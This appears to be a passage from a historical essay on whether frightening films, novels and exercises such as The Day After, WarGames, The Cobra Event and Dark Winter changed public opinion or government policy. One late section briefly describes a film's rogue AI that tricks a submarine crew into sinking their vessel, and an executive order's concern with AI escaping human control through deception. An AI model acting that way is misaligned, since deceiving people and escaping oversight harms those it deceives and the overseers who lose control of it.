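In the quickest study, *Before and After "The Day After"*, Adams and colleagues (1984) interviewed a national sample by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, reaching 510 people before the film and 418 afterwards. They asked about defence spending, a nuclear freeze, disarmament, how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be, and whether respondents felt they could do anything about it. None of the answers changed noticeably, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, sex and party.

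Answers did shift on one question: whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share who refused to pick either man rose from 47 per cent before the film to 58 per cent afterwards. The researchers took this as good news for Reagan, since fewer people now linked him with nuclear war. The journal version of the study, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), calls it a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the tendency of people to back their president when the country seems to be in danger. Overpeck mentions another poll, reported in *Time*, that also found more support for Reagan's nuclear policies after the film.

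With the survey's sample sizes, a change of less than about five points could easily be due to chance, so the study rules out a large swing towards a freeze but not a small one. Some of the people interviewed afterwards had probably just heard George Shultz defend the government's policy, which may have caused part of the swing towards Reagan.

### Attention, and where it came from

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman questioned the same people before and after the film. Viewers thought about nuclear war more than they had before, especially those with less education. They were also much more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival, but no more or less in favour of any policy. People who had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others also spent more time thinking about nuclear war.

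Stuart Oskamp and his colleagues attributed the burst of attention to the "media hoopla" rather than to the film. Several teams found that people who had not watched it also thought more about nuclear war. The extra attention faded within several weeks.

A smaller study in Knoxville, Tennessee, shows that the gain in salience was limited. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults before the broadcast and 232 after it. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues when asked for their main concern, but it did not change how important they rated nuclear war compared with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad. Viewers talked about nuclear weapons more than non-viewers, apparently because people who already talked about them were more likely to watch.

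National polls fit this quite well. According to Powell, 18 per cent of Americans in early December 1983 named something to do with nuclear war as the country's most important problem, twice the average for that year, while 52 per cent named the economy.

According to Fiske, so much attention changed so few opinions because thinking about an issue usually strengthens the view a person already holds. Overpeck gives an example from a television news programme that interviewed two families after the film. The Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, called the film propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called it a slap in the face to complacent people. Neither family could point to a particular part of the film that supported their view.

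### Whether fear made people give up

Many experts expected the film to cause psychological harm. Doctors from Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for the following day, and volunteers staffed telephone lines for distressed viewers, but few called. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) describes a telephone survey of parents on the night after the broadcast. As the researchers had predicted, older children were more upset than younger ones, because the events were frightening for what they meant rather than how they looked. The film was "not very upsetting overall", as far as the parents could tell.

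A subtler worry was that the film would frighten people without telling them what to do. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert and colleagues (1985) predicted that this would make viewers less inclined to try to stop a nuclear war. They gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after the film and to 316 students who had not seen it. The main finding was that viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons after the film, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The researchers guessed that all the discussion had made non-viewers think about nuclear war without the horror shown in the film, but they admitted that most other studies had not found anything similar. Students also chose for themselves whether to watch, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

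The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak tested the worry most directly, by surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and returning to the same people afterwards. *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) describes the reaction as "depressive". Fewer people than before expected to survive a nuclear war, and fewer wanted to. They also believed less strongly that their own actions could help prevent a war. But they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

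So half of the prediction came true. Viewers felt less able to make a difference, but they were more willing to try. What they did was modest, though. Some called a toll-free antinuclear number or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information. In a 1985 paper, Schofield and Pavelchak found no flood of letters or calls to the government or the networks. Overpeck, working from press reports, found that White House operators needed a day to count their calls and that ABC received about a thousand, mostly in favour of the film, or roughly one call for every 100,000 of its 100 million viewers.

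### Why the studies disagree

Adams and his colleagues found no change in people's sense of efficacy or in how likely they thought nuclear war was. Schofield and Pavelchak found that both had changed. The most likely reason is that the two teams began interviewing on different dates. Americans had been reading and arguing about the film for weeks by the evening of 20 November, so the publicity had already affected the people Adams's team interviewed before the broadcast. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier and measured more of its effect. If most of the effect came from the controversy, a survey that began on the night of the broadcast would miss most of it.

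The drawback of the earlier start was that much else happened in those weeks, including the arrival of the Pershing missiles. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes in their whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. They took this to mean that the controversy had affected everyone, which is plausible, but frightening news from Europe could also have caused the changes.

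Interviewing the same people twice also makes small changes easier to detect than interviewing two separate groups, because differences between the groups cannot hide those changes. But an interview about nuclear war may itself lead someone to think about nuclear war or watch the film.

Schofield and Pavelchak argued that the polls made the film seem to have had no effect because they concentrated on government policy. This criticism is largely fair. Support for a mutual freeze was already close to 80 per cent and could hardly rise much further. The film also recommended no policy, so a viewer could come away horrified and want either more missiles or fewer, as Reagan's diary shows. But the freeze movement and the White House were fighting over policy, and policy matters most to anyone who hopes a film will replace a disaster. It was therefore reasonable for pollsters to ask about it, though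 the results were disappointing.

Research on other films had similar results. A 1970 study of the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* found that it made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change which policies they preferred. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under the flag of the United Nations. Adams also polled people before and after this series. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), a conservative think tank that took the figures from a newspaper column, 49 per cent thought the United Nations was doing a good job before the series and 50 per cent did afterwards.

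### Climate disaster on film

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 Hollywood film, implausibly shows climate change freezing the northern hemisphere within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed Americans after its release and found that 83 per cent of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, against 72 per cent of those who had not. Some of that gap probably existed before the film, since people who already worry about the climate have more reason to see a film about it. Only about one adult in ten saw it in the cinema, so even if the film caused the whole gap, it would have raised national concern by about one percentage point.

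*Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), a British study by Thomas Lowe and colleagues, found that viewers left *The Day After Tomorrow* more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act, though many had no idea what they could do. They also thought extreme events were less likely than they had before, apparently because the film tied such events to a story they did not believe. *The Day After* avoided that problem by being fairly realistic.

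### Vividness in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can randomly assign people to vivid or plain messages, whereas film surveys cannot randomly assign people to a world without the film. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), a review of such experiments by the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, found little evidence that vivid information sways people's judgements more than dull information with the same content. The main exception was that a story about one person often swayed people more than a table of statistics. In a later experiment by Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues, people rated colourful messages as more persuasive than plain ones, although the colourful messages had not persuaded them any more. This helps to explain why people still believe that vividness persuades. Film-makers and exercise designers may make the same mistake when they take an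 audience's gasps as a sign of persuasion.

The evidence that fear persuades people is stronger than the evidence that vividness does. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. That would move a person from the middle of an unfrightened group to about the 61st percentile. Messages worked better when they included advice on how to protect oneself, but the researchers found no conditions in which frightening people made them less likely to act. This counts against the strong form of the prediction by Steyaert's team. However, most of these messages were about topics like smoking or vaccination, where people can act alone to reduce the danger.

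Other research compares learning about a risk from a description with learning about it from experience. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people could take three points for certain or gamble on an 80 per cent chance of four. Thirty-six per cent of those who read the odds gambled, compared with 88 per cent of those who had to discover the odds by sampling each option as often as they liked. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. The rare bad outcome, getting nothing, influenced people who read about it more than people who sampled, partly because most of the samplers stopped before they had seen it often. A 2018 review of more than 70,000 such choices found that the gap was robust and that small samples were its largest cause.

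Disasters resemble the sampled gamble. Someone who has lived for twenty years beside a river that floods on average once a century has about an 82 per cent chance of never having seen a flood, and so would judge from experience that the river is safe. The best theoretical argument for making imagined disasters is that they might correct this by supplying the missing experience. But a film of Kansas City burning shows only the bad outcome and gives viewers no sense of how many years pass without it, so they could easily come to overestimate the risk.

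Virtual reality comes closest to testing the idea. In *After the Virtual Flood* (2022), Jantsje Mol and colleagues put people through a simulated flood in a headset, then had them play a game in which they could spend money on flood protection. These participants invested more than people who had not experienced the flood. The simulated flood changed a decision, not just a mood. But the stakes were small, the home was make-believe, and participants could buy protection as soon as they took off the headset.

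### From audiences to officials

Nobody in these studies could order a missile withdrawn or a vaccine bought, which matters most for the findings about helplessness. Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from everyone else mainly in that they thought about nuclear war often and believed they could do something about it, while their opinions were only slightly stronger than average. A president or a health minister already has the power that ordinary viewers lacked, so a few weeks of extra attention could lead an official to act when it led the public only to worry. The virtual flood supports this, because the players had money and an obvious thing to spend it on.

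The finding that policy views don't change probably applies to officials too, and may be stronger for them, since they have usually argued for their positions in public and have staff who will remind them of it. If attention mainly strengthens existing views, a frightening film should make hawks more hawkish and supporters of disarmament more committed to it. Officials may be less likely to adopt the gloomier beliefs about food and shelter, since the people who said they learned most from *The Day After* were the young and politically inexperienced. An official who has read the studies behind the script has less to learn from the film, although one who is new to the job may know no more than any other viewer.

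The effect fades quickly in everyone, but this matters less for officials if the timing is right. Three weeks of concern could be decisive in the month when a budget is due, though it is useless for a programme that takes ten years to fund.

Averages also hide individual reactions. A survey of 928 people can show that a film did not change public opinion, but its results would look the same if the film had completely changed one viewer's mind, and only a few viewers have the power to change a policy. Audience research therefore cannot refute a claim that a film changed a particular president's mind, though it makes the claim less likely to be true, because such a change would be rare.

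## Novels and films that prompted governments to act

Letters, minutes and directives sometimes show whether a novel or film influenced a powerful person. British ministers before the First World War and three American presidents since 1983 left some record of taking a popular thriller seriously. In the best-documented cases, someone in authority asked whether the story could really happen, and specialists answered. The government's response depended heavily on who the specialists were and what they already wanted.

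### Spy novels and the Secret Service Bureau

In Erskine Childers's novel *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), two English yachtsmen discover a German plan to send an army across the North Sea in shallow boats. Members of Parliament from the east coast pressed Lord Selborne, who ran the Admiralty, to find out whether it could be done. *In the Service of Empire*, by Moran and Johnson, describes how naval intelligence sent a couple of experts to look at the German coast. They found shallow water, too few roads and railways, and no way of loading an army in secret. The director of naval intelligence thought the book was excellent as a novel but rubbish as a war plan.

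Childers's postscript to *The Riddle of the Sands* welcomed a new naval base in Scotland, which made it look as though the book had pushed the Admiralty to act. But the Admiralty had announced the base weeks before publication. Moran and Johnson still credit the novel with a profound effect on naval policy, though their own evidence hardly supports this. The clearest case of officials using Childers's work came in 1906, when a War Office planner thinking about raids on Germany asked him which islands had defences and where troops could land.

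William Le Queux worked harder than Childers to change policy. In his novel *The Invasion of 1910*, which the *Daily Mail* serialised from March 1906, a German army marches on London after about a hundred spies have cut telephone lines and destroyed bridges. Lord Roberts, a former commander of the British army who wanted compulsory military training, endorsed the story. The newspaper's owner changed the invaders' route to pass through towns where he could sell copies. The prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, called Le Queux a "pernicious scaremonger".

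The government nevertheless opened a new inquiry into invasion in 1907, and the serial was one of several pressures behind it. Hiley's *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* reports that in June the military correspondent of *The Times* led a group to the home of Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, to ask him to support an official inquiry. The committee met 16 times, heard Roberts repeat his argument that Britain could be invaded, and decided that no invasion could succeed while Britain kept a strong navy.

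Naval officers could check claims about boats and beaches, but hardly anyone in government could check claims about spies, because Britain had no proper counter-intelligence service. Lieutenant-Colonel James Edmonds, who ran a tiny War Office section, had to answer the spy claims. He had long been telling Richard Haldane, the secretary of state for war, that his section needed more money.

In July 1908 Haldane told the House of Commons that there was not the slightest evidence of a large German spy network, but in March 1909 he set up a committee to consider how much foreign espionage was going on. Edmonds, the main witness, reported 5 cases of suspected German spying in 1907, 47 in 1908 and 24 in the first three months of 1909. These figures could suggest a growing threat, but reports also rose with publicity about spies. Early in 1909 the *Weekly News*, which was about to serialise Le Queux's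 *Spies of the Kaiser*, offered readers £10 for information about foreign agents. Readers sent their sightings to Le Queux, who passed them to Edmonds.

Le Queux supplied five of the 24 cases, and Edmonds identified him to the committee only as a well-known author. One suspect was a cyclist who had sworn in German when Le Queux's car nearly hit him, and another was a Portsmouth hairdresser with an interest in naval gossip. *Staging the state of exception* (Morrison, 2025) quotes minutes in which Edmonds admitted that neither the police nor the Post Office had ever reported a case to the War Office. In *Early secret agents*, the journalist Phillip Knightley (1993) claims that Le Queux handed over fictional cases he had prepared for his novel. The committee's papers fit a milder version, in which he and his readers mistook ordinary foreigners for spies.

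The committee reported in July 1909 that it had no doubt about "an extensive system of German espionage". In October the government opened the Secret Service Bureau with two officers, Vernon Kell for work at home and Mansfield Cumming for work abroad. Their sections became MI5 and MI6.

Le Queux had put the number of German agents in Britain at more than five thousand. Morrison, relying on research in German records, reports that a few German residents sent home information about French shipping between 1903 and 1906, but were very reluctant to continue once Britain became the likely enemy. From 1911 the spymaster Gustav Steinhauer tried to build a network, and Moran and Johnson say he had no more than 20 poorly trained agents. Kell's office found no German spies in its first two years, according to the London Review of Books. So probably very few of the spies reported to the 1909 committee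 were real, and possibly none were.

Christopher Andrew, who wrote MI5's authorised history, agrees that most of them were "figments", but argues in *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau* that Kell later uncovered a real naval spy network that threatened British security. Historians dispute how that network ended. Andrew writes in *World War I* that MI5 rounded up every German naval agent of any significance in August 1914. The government announced 21 arrests at the time. Hiley, whose research the London Review of Books summarises, traced only eight arrests to Kell's order and called the larger story a "complete fabrication". On either account, there were at most tens of real spies.

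Moran and Johnson think the authorities might have taken months, perhaps years, longer to create a professional service without Le Queux. This claim about timing is believable, since Germany had announced faster warship building in late 1908 and Edmonds had been asking for money anyway. The director of military operations also wanted agents in Germany whom the government could disown if they were caught, and the new bureau provided them.

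Haldane seems never to have believed the stories. In a 1909 letter he called them "almost always ridiculous". He worried that they were making the public too nervous to let the army go overseas when it was needed. Morrison concludes that Haldane changed his public position because of the political climate, since he had seen no systematic evidence. Le Queux therefore influenced him indirectly, by frightening voters.

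Some people suffered for the mistake. Edmonds had given the 1909 committee a draft of a tougher secrecy law, and in 1911 Parliament rushed through a new Official Secrets Act that let courts convict a suspected spy without proof of any particular harmful act. Kell's men framed William Klare, a would-be spy against whom they had no evidence. They had a barber offer him a secret report on torpedoes, then arrested him with it in his hands.

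### *WarGames* and the 1984 computer directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials telephone numbers by computer until one connects him to NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He mistakes its war simulation for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night, four months before he saw *The Day After*. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed what followed from interviews and papers in the Reagan Library. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), he writes that Reagan brought up the film the following Wednesday, at a meeting with his advisers and 16 members of Congress about arms talks with the Soviet Union.

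In 1983, President Reagan described the plot of *WarGames* at a White House meeting because nobody else there had seen the film. Some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. He then asked General Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey returned a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think."

The question led to several studies and memoranda. Fifteen months later, in September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a classified order on the security of telecommunications and computers. Its main author was Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the directive, foreign powers were already extensively exploiting the government's new machines, and terrorists and criminals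 could also exploit them.

Vessey could answer within a week because a few specialists had worried about this for over a decade. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote a paper pointing out that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network that many people used from different places. Few officials paid attention. In 1980 the screenwriters of *WarGames*, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, went to see Ware because they doubted their own plot. They thought the military would keep its computers off the public telephone lines. Ware, who had helped design software for the real NORAD computer, told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

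Ware, the film's adviser, was also an old friend of Latham, whom Vessey had asked to answer Reagan's question. Latham had learned of the danger early on, partly through Ware. That would usually make his second opinion suspect, but he also had independent evidence. He had worked for the NSA and knew that it had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, so he assumed that others could do the same to the United States.

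*WarGames* is the strongest of the four cases for the influence of fiction. Reagan asked his question within days of seeing the film, the question set off the staff work, and specialists had gone many years without getting a president's attention. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents the film as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. It is fair to say that the film directly prompted the question, but less fair to say that it directly influenced the directive, which was mainly concerned with foreign interception, an old worry of the NSA, rather than teenage hackers. A real break-in was also in the news that summer, after young hackers from Milwaukee got into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

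Ware had said only that the break-in was plausible. The plot also depends on the military having given a computer control of its missiles, which it had not done.

NSDD-145, which the film had helped to produce, did not last long in its original form. In Kaplan's account, it put the NSA in charge of protecting computers nationwide, including those of businesses and private citizens, although the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas and a fierce defender of civil liberties, objected to a secret order that blurred this line. He sponsored what became the Computer Security Act of 1987, which undid part of the directive by giving a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, responsibility for the government's unclassified systems. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced the directive with one confined to national security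 systems.

### *The Cobra Event* and the drug stockpile

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in October 1997, a deranged scientist tests an engineered virus on New Yorkers. The infection begins like a cold, then attacks the brain and makes victims chew off their own lips and fingers. Preston, known for *The Hot Zone*, a non-fiction best-seller about Ebola, assured readers that the science in the novel was real or based on what was possible. He thanked more than a hundred experts, including members of Bill Clinton's administration.

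Clinton asked friends, cabinet members and even Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, what they thought of the book. After a meeting on another subject, he took John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, into the Oval Office and asked him whether the plot was plausible, according to an account that Liptak quotes in *Pathogen induced collapse*.

On 10 April 1998 Clinton discussed biological terrorism at the White House with scientists and members of his cabinet. The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), a record of a photograph from the meeting, names the geneticist Craig Venter, the Nobel prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg and Jerry Hauer, who ran emergency management in New York City. Martha Crenshaw, a terrorism scholar quoted in TIME, says the meeting took place because Clinton had read the novel. Clinton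 was impressed enough to have the experts also brief senior officials at the defence and health departments.

Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 62 in May, which assigned responsibilities for countering terrorists with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The administration asked Congress for about $300 million to begin stockpiling antibiotics, speed up vaccine research and train state and local authorities. In October he signed a budget that included roughly $51 million for a civilian stockpile of drugs and vaccines, which grew into the Strategic National Stockpile. Some officials told the *Washington Post* they were surprised by how fast the White House had moved.

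Clinton spoke openly about the book's influence. In January 1999 he told the *New York Times* that he had found it interesting and that Preston's sources "seemed fairly credible to me" (transcript, American Presidency Project). He said he had also read a novel, whose title he had forgotten, about terrorists shutting down telephone networks. The next day he announced a larger programme and joked about reading too many novels late at night. Richard Clarke, his counterterrorism coordinator, told reporters that the government knew of no imminent attack (*Press Briefing by Attorney General Janet Reno*, American Presidency Project, 1999).

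Officials had many other reasons to worry, most of which predated *The Cobra Event*. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had also tried biological weapons, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), a political science journal article, attributed the low death toll to impure sarin and a crude method of release, and suggested that the attack could otherwise have caused tens of thousands of casualties. Also in 1995, Iraq admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had made weapons containing anthrax and botulinum toxin. Clinton signed his first directive on terrorism with such weapons, Presidential Decision Directive 39, in June 1995, more than two years before the novel appeared, and Congress began funding training for city emergency crews in 1996.

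The Pentagon was also alarmed. In March 1998, a month before the White House meeting, more than 2,000 delegates from 70 countries attended a symposium on the subject in Atlanta. Speakers repeatedly mentioned the Defense Department's conclusion that biological warfare was one of the threats to which the United States was most vulnerable, according to an interview published by PBS. Clinton cited the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, as well as attacks on American embassies. The embassy bombings in Kenya and Tanzania happened in August 1998, so they could not have prompted the April meeting.

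Judging by what it bought, the administration prepared mostly for the disaster its specialists already had in mind. Antibiotics would do nothing against Preston's virus, but they treat anthrax, which was the planners' main fear. Lederberg is even said to have persuaded Preston, who had used anthrax in an early version of the story, to replace it with an engineered virus. The novel probably gained the subject the president's personal interest, which brought speed and money, and it was useful for promoting the policy afterwards. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, opened a 1999 article about the stockpile by discussing the book.

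MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) quoted C. J. Peters, a leading expert on dangerous viruses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as saying of the virus, "No way in hell it would work." Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, accused some popularisers and defence experts of "making a living out of scaring people". The magazine's critic pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo had launched at least nine biological attacks, all of which had failed. He wanted the money spent on diseases such as tuberculosis, which was killing about 3 million people a year.

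Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, argues that the Clinton administration made the threat of bioterrorism accepted wisdom despite informed dissent, including from some of its own officials. Terrorists did not go on to build anything like Cobra. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, describes their weapons since the 11 September 2001 attacks as crude and not very lethal, though it predicts that AI and synthetic biology will make pathogens easier to create.

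But letters containing anthrax did kill five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and the CDC used the stockpile to send antibiotics to people who might have been exposed. None of the other three episodes came closer to producing a better result in a real event. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, rather than the foreign terrorist officials had feared or a lone inventor of new viruses.

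### Who answers the question

Leaders are sensible to ask whether a story could happen, because the question turns a feeling into a request for evidence. A film or novel can prompt that question where a memorandum has failed to. The answer may be unreliable, though, because the people best placed to give it often have an interest in the result.

Edmonds wanted a bigger department and got one. The NSA gained authority from NSDD-145, and specialists in biological weapons gained money after the Clinton meeting. Officials who dismiss a threat can be just as self-interested. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, was delighted in 1908 to hear that Britain was safe from invasion as long as it kept a large modern fleet.

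American officials have usually disputed films about nuclear war. *Picturing Armageddon*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, gives several examples. When *On the Beach* (1959) showed fallout wiping out humanity, the government's information agency maintained that people in the southern hemisphere would need an ordinary basement at most. After *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a former deputy secretary of defense denied that anyone could authorise the use of a nuclear weapon without the president's approval, but it later emerged that some commanders could do so if they were unable to reach him. In 2025 the Missile Defense Agency responded to *A House of Dynamite* by claiming a 100 per cent success rate for its interceptors, while an arms-control group put the figure at 55 per cent in carefully controlled tests.

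These dismissals also show that the famous cases are a selective sample. People remember *WarGames* because a directive followed it. Most frightening stories prompt at most a press release, and historians don't go looking for the ones that led to no directive.

The experts are better judged by whether they knew anything that did not come from the story than by their motives. Latham did, because his old agency was already breaking into other countries' computers, as the boy in the film broke into NORAD's. Clinton's advisers knew a good deal about anthrax, smallpox and the attacks in Japan, though several moved in the same small circle as Preston's sources. Much of Edmonds's evidence was letters from people who had been reading about spies, which he offered as proof that the novelist was right.

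### *Mission: Impossible* and Executive Order 14110

The most recent and weakest example is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It was then the most extensive American government action on artificial intelligence. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the two had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes the villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, tricks a submarine crew into sinking their own vessel. If Biden had not already been concerned about AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

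Many headline writers credited a Tom Cruise film with inspiring the order. Reed was more careful, taking for granted that Biden was worried before he saw it. He listed other things that had struck the president, including fake images of Biden and his dog, and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

The government's work on AI was well under way before the film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Biden dropped in on a meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023 and met researchers and critics of the industry in San Francisco in June. On 21 July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which also announced that it was developing an executive order. Reed gave no date for the screening, but even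 if Biden saw the film on its opening day, nine days is not long enough for it to have started that process.

The order's contents support the same conclusion. It required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. It also covered privacy, discrimination, jobs and the labelling of AI-generated material, none of which has much to do with the Entity. The closest match is the definition of the most powerful models, which mentions systems that could escape human control through deception. But AI researchers had discussed that danger for years, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

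The evidence that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* influenced Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is one aide's anecdote, told to a reporter as the White House was promoting the order. There is no public record of Biden asking anyone whether the film's events could happen, and no AI system in 2023 could do what the Entity, the film's AI, does. No official has described a memorandum, a briefing or a change to the draft order that followed the screening. The film may well have made Biden more uneasy about AI, but that is a small effect, since he had already heard from experts and his staff were already writing the policy.

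The order lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, ending the requirement to report on powerful models. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to test such models after Biden signed the order. The new administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

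## Dark Winter and the American smallpox programme

On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve current and former American officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, in which they tried to contain a simulated smallpox epidemic. By the end of 2002 the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American and announced a plan to vaccinate about ten million people as a precaution against an attack. People have credited Dark Winter with the first decision and blamed it for the second. But both decisions also followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, and the anthrax letters sent weeks later. The government had also signed its first contract for new vaccine nine months before the exercise.

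The idea came from John Hamre, the former deputy secretary of defense whom Clinton had once asked about *The Cobra Event*. Hamre now ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Dark Winter*, the Center for Health Security's web page about the exercise, lists the main designers as Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, doctors at a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, and Randall Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a non-profit research organisation. A terrorism institute in Oklahoma City, where the fictional epidemic begins, paid for the exercise.

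### The players and the script

The players acted as the National Security Council, the committee of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the heads of the CIA and the FBI, jobs they had held. Jerome Hauer, who had attended Clinton's 1998 meeting on biological terrorism, played the head of FEMA. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists questioned Nunn at mock press conferences, and about 60 observers watched.

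The full script is public (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, *Dark Winter*, 2001). The designers gave the players information through briefings, news summaries, video clips made to look like live television, and private memos. The attorney general got a memo on emergency powers, including martial law, while the head of the CIA got satellite intelligence about Iraq. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) says the organisers worked the players' decisions into the story as far as they could, which makes Dark Winter an advanced tabletop exercise in FEMA's terms.

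The first meeting is set on 9 December 2002. The players have gathered to discuss Iraqi troops on the border of Kuwait when Nunn announces that there is smallpox in Oklahoma City. Doctors have confirmed 20 cases and suspect 30 more in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine. In a line the designers wrote for him, Keating says he wants to promise all 3.5 million Oklahomans a dose within 72 hours.

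O'Toole, playing a health official, offered three ways to share out the vaccine. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and essential workers would leave 8.9 million doses. Vaccinating everyone in the three affected cities would leave 6.1 million, or 1.4 million if every state also received some. The players chose to vaccinate contacts and essential workers, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). This is close to ring vaccination, in which health workers trace and vaccinate patients' contacts to stop the disease from spreading further.

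By the second meeting, on 15 December, there are 2,000 cases in 15 states, 300 people are dead and only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remain. Crowds have mobbed vaccination clinics, and a riot in Philadelphia has killed two people. During the meeting the players learn that the governor of Texas has closed the border with Oklahoma. They order a crash programme to make more vaccine and accept some from Russia.

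In the script, the vaccine runs low because officials give in to political pressure, not because ring vaccination uses so much of it. Two days after the first meeting, they send a million doses to each of the three original states. They then send half a million to each of 12 others, and the armed forces take 1.75 million. Those shipments total 10.75 million doses, which accounts for the entire drop. The players had chosen a narrower policy, but it had hardly any time to work. Real officials might well have given in too, but the exercise did not test whether ring vaccination could work.

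At the third meeting, set on 22 December, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine. The vaccine had run out, and the next supply was at least four weeks away. O'Toole showed the players a graph projecting 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February. In her notes she called these numbers "highly speculative", and CIDRAP News reports that the experts described them as the worst case and expected to contain the epidemic. The exercise ended with anonymous letters to three newspapers demanding that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

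### The seven lessons

O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby drew seven lessons, which CIDRAP News summarises:

- Leaders don't know what a biological attack is like or what they could do about one.
- Their decisions would depend on information from doctors and health departments.
- Without enough vaccine or drugs they have few options.
- Hospitals couldn't cope with mass casualties.
- Leaders need expert medical advice until the epidemic is over.
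- Federal and state governments may want different things and may not know who has the legal power to act.
- An epidemic ends only if people cooperate, so leaders have to earn their trust.

O'Toole and Inglesby had designed the exercise they were interpreting, and some of these lessons were assumptions they had put into it. They decided that the vaccine would run out and that hospitals would close their doors, so the players could not have discovered either, and the size of the real stockpile was already public.

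The lessons about leaders have better support because the players were improvising. Keating told the other players that he and his fellow governors would not let them turn states into "leper colonies". Some players wanted to quarantine whole areas before they understood what that would involve. John White, a former deputy secretary of defense who played the secretary, said afterwards that he had been tentative for most of the exercise because the subject was so unfamiliar. He had spent years in government, and a written report probably could not have shown him this about himself.

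### Attention before and after 11 September

Within a month of the exercise, on 23 July 2001, Nunn told a House hearing that Dark Winter had been only a test, but that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Accounts of the exercise were already becoming exaggerated. *Terrorism* (Cole 2001), a short item on a military news site, listed among the results that panic and violence had killed more people than the disease. In the script, smallpox kills about 800 people and violence kills a handful.

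Few people outside Washington noticed Dark Winter. According to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh medical school's magazine, most of those who heard about the exercise were not very alarmed.

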